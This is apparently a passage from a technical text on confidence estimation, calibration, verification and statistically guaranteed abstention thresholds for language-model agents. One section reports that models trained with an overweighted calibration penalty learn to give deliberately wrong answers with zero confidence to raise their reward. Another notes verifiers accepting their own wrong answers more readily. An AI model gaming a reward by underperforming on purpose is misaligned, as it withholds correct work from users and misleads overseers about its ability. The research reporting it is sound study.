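| Verifier | Text | One call, sometimes as long as the solving |

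### Three measures of an estimator

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures calibration. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |average confidence in b − share correct in b|

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

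Brier score = (1/N) · Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, report an unusually clear case where these measures diverge. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. The model attempted them all over the next three weeks. The main analysis covers the 87 conjectures that were well formed and still open when the model gave its forecasts. The model solved nine of these, with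 proofs that a computer could check.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's stated probabilities add up to about 54 expected solutions, but it solved only 9 of the 87 conjectures. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, and its Brier score was 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. It still tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it solved, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70.

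Whether these estimates are useful depends on how the threshold is set. A mathematician who has time for 17 attempts needs only the ranking, and would do far better with the 17 highest-rated conjectures than with 17 picked at random. A designer who wants an agent to act on the safest half of its cases also needs only the ranking. But suppose a solution scores 1, a failed attempt −1 and no attempt 0. The threshold is then 0.5, and every stated probability meets it, so the model would attempt all 87 conjectures and score 9 − 78 = −69, compared with 0 for the always-abstain baseline.

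The study probably exaggerates the model's usual overconfidence. The model chose the problems itself and kept those it rated highly, which tends to select problems it has overrated.

Each measure also has limitations. ECE depends on how the bins are drawn, and a model can reach an ECE of zero by always stating its overall accuracy. The Brier score penalises that strategy, but it also rewards accuracy. Of two perfectly calibrated models, one that is right 99% of the time and always states 99% scores 0.0099, while one that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% scores 0.21. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size. On a model that Damani and colleagues had trained only for accuracy, the token probabilities of the answer had an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.36, while a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.55 and an ECE of 0.10. The token probabilities were better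 for picking out the answers most likely to be right, even though they were much less well calibrated.

### Confidence in recent models

Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions involved spatial reasoning and a quarter involved exact calculation. Another quarter asked for a specific word from a well-known book, and the rest asked for facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses at random among the four options and always states 25%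 has an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103 (lower is better). Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, and nearly always stated a confidence of either about 25% or between 80% and 100%. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but did not improve further at the high setting, where it scored 0.121.

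ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the evidence for this is thin. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, with 82.7% correct, and it tied for the best Brier score. A human volunteer is a better illustration of the difference. With internet access and a minute per question, the volunteer got only 70.5% right but had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best models. The volunteer's confidence must have been more informative to make up for the lower accuracy.

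Low confidence in an answer is also a poor guide to whether a question has an answer at all. In *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) used nine datasets to compare several ways of deciding when to abstain. They counted a decision as correct if the system answered when it would have been right or abstained when it would have been wrong. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, token probabilities led to the correct decision in 60.6% of cases on average, and stated confidence in 58.7%. Stated confidence led to the correct decision in 80.4% of cases on ordinary school maths problems, but in only 50.1% on a set that mixed solvable and unsolvable problems.

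Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that in such cases a model often answers a different question from the one the user asked. Their alternative gives a model only the solver's reasoning and asks it to reconstruct the question. If the reconstruction differs too much from the original, the system abstains. This method raised the average for gpt-oss-120b to 76.2%.

### Recalibration

When confidence estimates rank cases well but their values are wrong, recalibration can correct the values. *Temperature scaling* does this with a single number T. It turns the confidence c into log-odds, ln(c / (1 − c)), divides by T, and turns the result back into a probability. The designer picks the T whose probabilities best fit the labelled cases. With T = 2, a confidence of 99% becomes 91%, and 95% becomes 81%. If the model assigns a raw score to each option in a list, the designer can instead divide all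 those scores by T before turning them into probabilities.

Temperature scaling fits only one number, T, so it needs few labelled cases, but it can't correct every kind of error. For any T, a confidence of 50% stays at 50% and a confidence above 50% stays above it. It therefore could not have corrected the forecasts about the conjectures, which were all at least 50% when the true rates were all below 40%.

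*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It sorts the labelled cases by score and starts each one at its outcome, 1 or 0. Wherever a group of cases has a higher average than the next group up, the method merges the two and gives both the combined average. It repeats this until no such pair remains. The result is a step function that maps each score to a probability.

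The table of conjectures shows how merging works if we treat each band as a group. The solution rate rises from 4.8% to 37.5% over the first four bands, then drops to 0% in the last, which contains only one conjecture. The method merges the last two bands, which together have three solutions out of nine, so any stated probability of 80% or more becomes 33.3%. Suppose a solution scores 8 and a failed attempt −1, which gives a threshold of 0.111. With the original probabilities, the model would attempt everything and score 72 − 78 = −6. With the recalibrated ones, it would attempt only the 26 conjectures it had rated at 70% or more, solve six of them, and score 48 − 20 = 28. This calculation is biased in the method's favour because it fits and tests the map on the same conjectures. Nine solutions are also too few for a reliable map, and any map can fail when new cases differ from the labelled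 ones.

Neither method can repair a poor ranking. Temperature scaling of a single score keeps all the cases in the same order, and isotonic regression keeps the order or creates ties. The safest half of the cases therefore stays the same, with the same errors, apart from how the system breaks any ties. Recalibration helps the designer find the right point on the risk-coverage curve but doesn't lower the curve. In the IT ticket experiment, recalibration could turn GPT-4o-mini's 100% confidence on every ticket into 45.9%, which is enough to show that the system should defer every ticket, but not which tickets it would route correctly.

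### Training a model to state honest probabilities

Designers can also train a model to give better probabilities in the first place. Standard reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a model with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance earns nothing, so this training encourages confident guessing. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and subtract the squared error of that confidence from the reward:

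reward = y − (q − y)²

As before, y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

p − [p · (1 − q)² + (1 − p) · q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The second term on the right is zero only when q = p, so the model gets the highest reward by stating the true probability. That reward is p², which increases with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be correct.

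A scoring rule is *proper* if honest probabilities get the best expected score. Squared error is proper, but the absolute difference between q and y is not. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Under the absolute penalty, stating 70% has an expected loss of 0.42 and stating 100% has a loss of 0.30, so the model can lower its expected loss by exaggerating. Under the squared penalty, stating 70% has the lower expected loss, at 0.21 compared with 0.30 for stating 100%.

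Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Training for correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37, while the new reward gave 62.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.03. On six other datasets, the ECE was 0.21 with the new reward and 0.46 with training for correctness alone. Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from asking the model to reason about its uncertainty. When the model trained only for correctness received the same instructions, its ECE fell only to 0.34.

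If the squared penalty carries too much weight, a model can earn more by giving a wrong answer on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared rewards of this kind in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, looking for ones that a model could exploit. If the penalty counts double, an honest model with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. With a 30% chance of being right, the model expects −0.12 from its best answer. It gets 0 if it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence, which makes its confidence perfectly accurate but its answer useless.

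Tan and colleagues observed this behaviour in training. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random from each question.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
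| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Accuracy fell proportionally more on hard questions, as expected from the incentive, and some responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The size of the effect varied widely between datasets. Doubling the squared error hardly affected accuracy on one set of maths problems but reduced it to almost zero on another.

Tan and colleagues also prove a connection between these rewards and the decision rule. For a given threshold t, the agent scores 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and it acts whenever its stated confidence c is at least t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a correct answer scores c − c²/2 and a wrong one −c²/2. Doubling these gives 2c − c² and −c², the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Training on that reward therefore in effect trains the model for a whole range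 of error penalties at once.

A designer can give more weight to settings with heavy penalties for errors. With payoffs of (1, −t/(1 − t), 0), the same averaging gives a reward of c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, which penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with rewards of this kind were generally less overconfident than those trained for correctness alone. But good incentives don't guarantee good training results. This particular reward offers no incentive to answer wrongly, yet accuracy on medium-difficulty problems in one maths dataset was 22.6%, compared with 39.4% under the correctness reward. All the models tested were small, and larger ones may respond differently.

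### Errors that solver and estimator share

Suppose a solver answers 100 medical questions and gets 60 right. Of the 40 errors, 10 are arithmetic mistakes that the estimator detects and scores at 0.20. The other 30 come from outdated information about a drug interaction. The estimator relies on the same information, so it scores these answers at 0.95, just like the correct ones.

Under payoffs of (1, −8, 0), the threshold is 0.889. The agent acts on 90 answers with a confidence of 0.95, gets 30 of them wrong, and scores 60 − 240 = −180. A threshold above 0.95 would block all 90 answers, including the 60 correct ones. Recalibration would lower the confidence to 0.67, the true share of correct answers in the group, and the agent would then abstain on everything and score 0, which prevents the harm but makes the agent useless. If the scores varied a little at random, a higher threshold would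 remove right and wrong answers in equal proportion, and the selective risk would stay at about one third.

The estimator is most likely to share the solver's errors when both are the same model. For example, if confidence is based on agreement among samples, a model with an outdated belief can give the same wrong answer every time and get a high confidence score. Zollo and colleagues point out that the calibration error of such a score is at most the sum of two gaps, one between the score and the true rate of agreement, and the other between agreement and correctness. Their method can shrink the first gap with more unlabelled questions, but not the second. They report that it substantially improved calibration across five tasks and nine reasoning models, so agreement must have matched correctness fairly well on those tasks.

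Using a different model helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of over 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 160 of about 12,000 questions were answered wrongly by all 37 models tested. On one question they all chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of the 37 did. Some of these cases may be mistakes in the answer key, which would make the models' errors look more alike than they are.

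Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models tend to make the same errors. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, an answer they agreed on would be wrong only 2% of the time. But if both are wrong on 12% of questions, and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, an agreed answer is wrong 9% of the time.

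*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger overlap in models' errors. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. Part of the vote's lower accuracy must come from giving weaker models the same weight as the best one.

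### Checking by the same model and by another

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models on nine tasks. It measured a verifier's gain as the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the solver's overall accuracy. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked answers from related models, and largest when they checked answers from other model families. The more a solver's answers resembled the verifier's own, the more often the verifier accepted wrong ones.

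This pattern may have two other causes. Newer reasoning models already check their work while solving, so another check by the same model has fewer errors left to catch. Lu and colleagues found signs of this checking in 96% of the responses from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models. A strong verifier also has more room to improve a weak solver's results than its own, and comparisons between model families include many such pairs.

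A fair test of whether a verifier favours its own answers has to allow for how lenient the verifier is in general and how hard each solver's errors are to spot. *Verification Mirage* (2026) uses a statistical model to adjust for both on medical image questions, then estimates how much more readily a verifier accepts its own wrong answers than those of other models. Results on difficult mathematics in *Hard2Verify* (2025) show why this is necessary. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at finding errors in its own solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 also found Gemini's errors the hardest to catch, so at least part of the difficulty lay in the errors themselves rather than in a bias by Gemini towards its own work.

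Some of the bias comes from how a designer presents the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer presented as the user's. A designer can reduce this effect by putting the answer into a fresh conversation without saying where it came from. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares this approach with using another model. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code and text containing 150 planted errors. A fresh session of the same model and a session of GPT-5.4 did about equally well overall but found partly different errors. Together, one review by each found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The result is also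 weak evidence because the records of the Claude reviews lack the model's original output.

Newer models' verdicts may match their stated confidence more consistently. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a closer match in GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro than in earlier models. But a verifier relying on outdated information can still approve a wrong answer, even when its verdict matches its confidence.

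A check by the same model can still catch errors when it uses information that the solver didn't. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists ways to do this, including comparing several attempts and investigating where they disagree, concentrating on a single claim, and looking up a source. The kind of task matters too. Lu and colleagues found larger gains in mathematics and logic puzzles than in factual questions. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking a fact from memory takes the same knowledge as answering the question.

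A current reference work is likely to be more useful for the 30 errors about the drug interaction than another assessment from a model trained on similar texts. Suppose a lookup catches 24 of these errors and wrongly rejects none of the correct answers. The agent would be left with 60 correct answers and 6 wrong ones that it can't tell apart. Their recalibrated confidence would be 0.91, above the threshold of 0.889, and the agent would score 60 − 48 = 12 by acting on them.

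## Setting the threshold from data, and what the guarantee covers

In the last example, the confidence of 0.91 came from 60 right answers and 6 wrong ones, and it was just above the threshold of 0.889. Sixty-six cases are weak evidence that the true accuracy is also above the threshold. An agent with a true error rate of 17% would lose about half a point per answer by acting, but it would still make 6 or fewer errors in 66 answers about 5% of the time. A designer therefore needs to know how far to trust an error rate measured on a limited number of cases. The same question arises when the confidence scores aren't reliable probabilities and the designer sets the threshold by counting errors on labelled cases.

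### Reading a risk-coverage curve

Suppose a solver answers 1,000 labelled questions and gets 200 wrong. Two confidence estimators, A and B, score the same answers. The table counts the errors among the answers that each estimator scores highest.

| Coverage | Answers accepted | Wrong with A | Selective risk with A | Wrong with B | Selective risk with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 2 | 1% | 6 | 3% |
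| 40% | 400 | 8 | 2% | 12 | 3% |
| 60% | 600 | 24 | 4% | 18 | 3% |
| 80% | 800 | 72 | 9% | 48 | 6% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 200 | 20% |

On a plot of selective risk against coverage, the curve for A starts near zero and gets steadily steeper. The curve for B starts higher, stays flat up to 60% coverage and then rises sharply. Both reach 20% risk at full coverage, where the estimator makes no difference because the agent answers everything.

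The *area under the risk-coverage curve* is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. If we join the points with straight lines and treat the curves as flat below 20% coverage, the area is 0.053 for both estimators. But a designer who can tolerate 2% errors gets 40% coverage from A and can't use B at any level in the table, while one who can tolerate 6% gets 80% coverage from B and only about 68% from A. The area doesn't show this difference because it includes levels of coverage at which the designer would never run the system.

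The area also mixes the quality of the solver with that of the estimator. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with an ideal one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If the solver's overall accuracy is a, the ideal accuracy at coverage c is

1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

With an 80% accurate solver, the ideal system makes no errors up to 80% coverage and has an area of 0.021. The other 0.032 in the example comes from imperfect ranking. A 95% accurate solver would have an area of only 0.05 even if its estimator ranked answers at random.

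A designer who knows the payoffs should check the error rate among the answers added by each increase in coverage, as well as the average across all accepted answers. With payoffs (1, −8, 0), accepting 600 answers with estimator A scores 384 points. Accepting 800 scores only 152, because 48 of the extra 200 answers are wrong. Yet the selective risk at 80% coverage is still 9%, below the break-even error rate of 11.1%. A designer who capped selective risk at 10% and then maximised coverage would therefore score 232 points less than by accepting 600.

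### From an observed error rate to a guarantee

Suppose the designer wants a selective risk of at most 5%. With estimator A, 4% of the 600 highest-scored answers were wrong, but the true risk could still be above 5% if that sample was lucky. The designer can allow for this as follows.

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds, and choose δ, the acceptable probability of ending up with a threshold that breaks the limit.
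2. Run the solver and the estimator on labelled cases that played no part in building either.
3. For each threshold, count the accepted answers and the errors among them.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate at each threshold.
5. Choose the threshold with the most coverage whose bound is within the limit. If there is none, the data can't support the limit.

With n accepted answers and k errors, the exact bound b is the solution of

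Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n. At an error rate of b, the probability of seeing k or fewer errors would be exactly δ. For 24 errors in 600 answers and δ = 0.05, the bound is 5.6%, so this threshold fails.

Testing several thresholds raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same answers, so the true chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides δ by the number of thresholds. With five thresholds and δ = 0.05, each has to be tested at the 0.01 level.

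| Coverage with A | Observed error rate | Bound at δ = 0.05 | Bound at δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 40% | 2% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| 60% | 4% | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| 80% | 9% | 10.8% | 11.6% |
| 100% | 20% | 22.2% | 23.1% |

The designer should choose the threshold that gives 40% coverage.

Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the correction by testing few thresholds. Their method sorts the labelled cases by confidence and first tests the threshold in the middle. It moves towards more coverage if the bound is within the limit and towards less if it isn't, halving the range each time. This takes 13 steps for 5,000 cases, so δ is divided by 13 instead of 5,000.

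They set δ to 0.001 in their experiments on images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the threshold chosen for a 2% limit had an observed error rate of 1.2% on the labelled images. On ImageNet, with five times as many labelled images, the observed rate for the same limit was 1.6%. The safety margin shrinks as the number of accepted cases grows. The error rates on separate test images were all below their bounds. When they counted an ImageNet answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five guesses, they could guarantee an error rate of at most 2% at 59% coverage.

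*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, the hypothesis is that the error rate exceeds the limit, and the designer may use the threshold only if the test rejects that hypothesis. This allows a less conservative correction for testing many thresholds, called *fixed-sequence testing*. The designer orders the thresholds before seeing the labelled cases, usually from strictest to loosest, tests each one at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. A threshold with an error rate above the limit can be accepted only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

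With a limit of 6% in the example, the Bonferroni correction allows 40% coverage. Fixed-sequence testing allows 60%, because the first three thresholds pass, with bounds of 3.1%, 3.6% and 5.6%. If the first threshold in the sequence accepts too few answers, it cannot pass and the procedure stops immediately. In a test on ImageNet with a limit of 15%, Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images.

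### How many cases a guarantee needs

If the agent makes no errors on the accepted cases, the equation for the bound reduces to

(1 − b)^n = δ, so n = ln δ / ln(1 − b)

At δ = 0.05, n is 299 for b = 1% and 2,995 for b = 0.1%. With no errors, the bound is about 3/n. Each error raises the required n considerably.

| Errors among accepted answers | Accepted answers needed for 1% | Accepted answers needed for 0.1% |
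|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 |

These numbers are for a single threshold and count only accepted answers. An agent with 40% coverage needs about 750 labelled cases to certify an error rate of at most 1%, and about 7,500 to certify 0.1%. If a doctor takes two minutes to label each case, labelling 7,500 takes 250 hours. A Bonferroni correction for 100 thresholds raises the number of accepted answers needed for the 1% limit from 299 to 757.

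An agent also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. With a true error rate of 0.5%, it would get through 299 answers without an error only 22% of the time.

### Results on language models

In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) applied this kind of procedure to seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used semantic entropy, computed from ten responses to each question, as the confidence score. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, which is multiple-choice, and TriviaQA, which asks for free-text answers. They randomly split each dataset in half, chose the threshold on one half and tested it on the other, and repeated this 100 times.

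With a limit of 10% on TriviaQA, the exact bound gave a usable threshold for every model in every split. The average error rates on the test halves were between 8.6% and 9.2%. A limit of 5% was much harder to meet.

| Model, on TriviaQA | Error rate at full coverage | Coverage with a 10% limit | Coverage with a 5% limit | Splits with no threshold for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 51.7% | 23.8% | 34 |
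| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 56.7% | 29.9% | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 93.7% | 71.6% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 99.9% | 62.1% | 0 |

Qwen2.5-14B made fewer errors than Llama-3.1-8B at full coverage but had lower coverage under a 5% error limit. Semantic entropy evidently ranked Llama's answers more accurately than Qwen's. A more accurate solver is therefore not always the better choice for an agent that must meet a strict error limit.

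The choice of bound also affects whether a usable threshold exists. Dong and Shinnou tried a simpler formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed error rate. For 24 errors in 600 answers, it gives an upper bound of 9.0%, compared with 5.6% from the exact method. With this formula and a 5% error limit on TriviaQA, six of the seven models had no usable threshold in any split.

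In two cases, the average error rate on the test halves was above the limit. With a 5% limit on CommonsenseQA, Vicuna-13B had a usable threshold in only 14 of the 100 splits, and its average error rate in those was 5.5%. Vicuna-7B on TriviaQA had one in a single split, with an error rate of 5.7%. A weak model tends to pass only when the labelled half is unusually favourable by chance. This is consistent with the guarantee because finding no threshold counts as a success under it. If a model can't meet the limit at any threshold, the procedure may still approve one, with a probability of up to δ, and every threshold it approves will exceed the limit. If a designer keeps drawing new labelled samples until one passes, the eventual approval is no evidence that the threshold meets the limit.

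The experiments also depart from the proof by using the full δ instead of dividing it by the number of thresholds. The stated reason is that they follow fixed-sequence testing, but that method stops at the first failure, while the published procedure continues and keeps the loosest threshold that passes. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the experimental results, although the average error rates were below the limit in all the other cases.

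### A guarantee that holds only on average

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) offers a simpler rule with a weaker guarantee. The rule applies to any bounded loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. Selective risk doesn't have this property. If the 200 highest-scored answers contain two errors, both in the top 10, raising the threshold from accepting all 200 to accepting only those 10 increases the selective risk from 1% to 20%.

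The share of all cases in which the agent acts and is wrong does have the property, because a higher threshold can only remove errors. With n labelled cases, the rule is to take the lowest threshold for which

(errors among accepted answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

For the 600 answers accepted with estimator A, this gives 25 / 1,001, or 2.5%. But this measure doesn't account for coverage. An agent that acts on only 50 of the 1,000 cases and gets 24 wrong has the same 2.5%.

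The guarantee is also an average over all the labelled samples the designer might have drawn, so any one sample may lead to a threshold that breaks the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on images of growths in the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of each growth that the system missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%. A designer who sets a threshold once and uses it for a year would probably prefer the stronger guarantee, which limits the probability of choosing a threshold that breaks the limit.

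*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to losses that can rise as well as fall. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adapts it to systems that choose actions, and adjusts how they choose instead of adjusting a threshold inside the loss.

### Individual answers, labels and changes to the system

All these guarantees are about averages. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the risk is the loss averaged over the distribution of test cases. A user can't read this average as the chance that a particular answer is wrong. In the example, 4% of the 600 answers accepted with estimator A were wrong, but 8% of the 200 with the lowest scores were wrong.

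The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted a response as correct if it scored at least 0.6 on a measure of sentence similarity to the reference answer. If such a measure wrongly accepts 1% of the answers that the agent gives, a certified error limit of 1% is really a limit of 2%. Labels can also mark correct answers as wrong. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) examined 100 answers that their system had given confidently but that were marked wrong against the answer key. Of these, 62% were valid alternatives or differed only slightly from the expected wording.

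The guarantee holds only if the labelled cases and the future ones come from the same source, and the solver and estimator stay the same. If the designer switches to a new version of the model or rewrites the prompt, the old error counts no longer apply.

### Questions from a new domain

Kamath and colleagues studied what happens when a model gets questions from outside its training dataset. They trained BERT, an early language model, to answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from a dataset called SQuAD. Each test then mixed equal numbers of questions from SQuAD and one of five other datasets, which included news articles and trivia. The model answered about 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 40% to 48% of the questions from four of the other datasets and 18% from the fifth.

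The model's probabilities were lower on the unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to match the drop in accuracy. Answers given a probability of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on the other datasets. A designer who set a threshold of 0.6 using only SQuAD questions would have badly underestimated the error rate on the unfamiliar ones. No single recalibration map could correct this, because the same score corresponds to two different error rates.

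Kamath and colleagues instead trained a second, small model to predict whether each answer was right. Its inputs were the five highest probabilities and the lengths of the answer and the passage. They trained the best version on questions from SQuAD and one of the other datasets, then tested it on a different one. The table gives the highest coverage at which 80% or 90% of the accepted answers were right.

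| Source of confidence | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Second model, trained on SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Second model, trained on SQuAD and one other dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Ideal ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Exposure to some unfamiliar questions helped even when the test questions were unfamiliar in a different way. The benefit was greatest when the two datasets were similar and nearly disappeared when all the test questions came from one source, so the main difficulty was comparing confidence across different kinds of question. These coverage figures measure how good the ranking was, but a designer would not know which threshold gives 80% accuracy in a new domain.

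A designer can also add a test for unfamiliar cases. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos and colleagues set one threshold for rejecting unfamiliar images and another for the classifier's output, with a guarantee for both. The system rejected over 99% of 10,000 images from a different collection. But the guarantee for the first threshold only limits how often the system rejects familiar images by mistake. It doesn't cover how often the system detects unfamiliar ones, because the labelled cases contained no images from the other collection.

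The question-answering model was still right on nearly half of the new questions in some datasets, so abstaining on everything unfamiliar would be too cautious. Dong and Shinnou's results on newer models don't show how well a threshold works on a different dataset, because both halves of each split came from the same one.

### Groups within the average

A guarantee can hold overall while a small group of users gets far worse results. For example, if 95% of the accepted answers have an error rate of 1% and the other 5% have an error rate of 21%, the overall error rate is 2%.

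Abstention can widen such gaps. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested selective classifiers on five image and text datasets. Average accuracy rose on all five as coverage fell, but the worst group's accuracy did not always rise. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. On CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose. The other three datasets had mixed results.

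The cause is often a shortcut that works for most cases. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, and these patients matter most because they may not have been treated. If the model confidently rules out fluid because there is no tube, a higher threshold won't block the error.

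Jones and colleagues define the margin of an answer as its confidence if the answer is right, and the negative of its confidence if the answer is wrong. They prove that for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, including the normal distribution, a higher threshold raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below 50%. Average accuracy usually starts well above 50%, which helps explain why abstention looks reliable when a designer checks only the average.

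They also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them across the groups at random. The real classifiers did worse than the hypothetical ones on the worst group, so their abstentions favoured groups that already had high accuracy. Training the model to minimise the loss on its worst group largely removed the problem, and a higher threshold then helped every group. But this training requires group labels, which designers often lack. The models were small and trained for single tasks, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current language models.

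A designer who knows the groups can certify each one separately. With an error limit of 1%, this takes 299 accepted answers from each group if no errors are found. If a group makes up 5% of the accepted answers, the designer needs about 6,000 accepted answers in total to get 299 from that group.

### Why real systems fall short of the ideal

A designer can use the guarantee to find where on the curve the agent can safely operate, but the guarantee doesn't improve the curve. Rabanser and Papernot divide the gap between a real system and the ideal ranking into five parts: cases that are unpredictable from the available information, any weakness of the solver on the task, any errors in how the estimator ranks answers, random variation in a limited sample, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and changes in the data.

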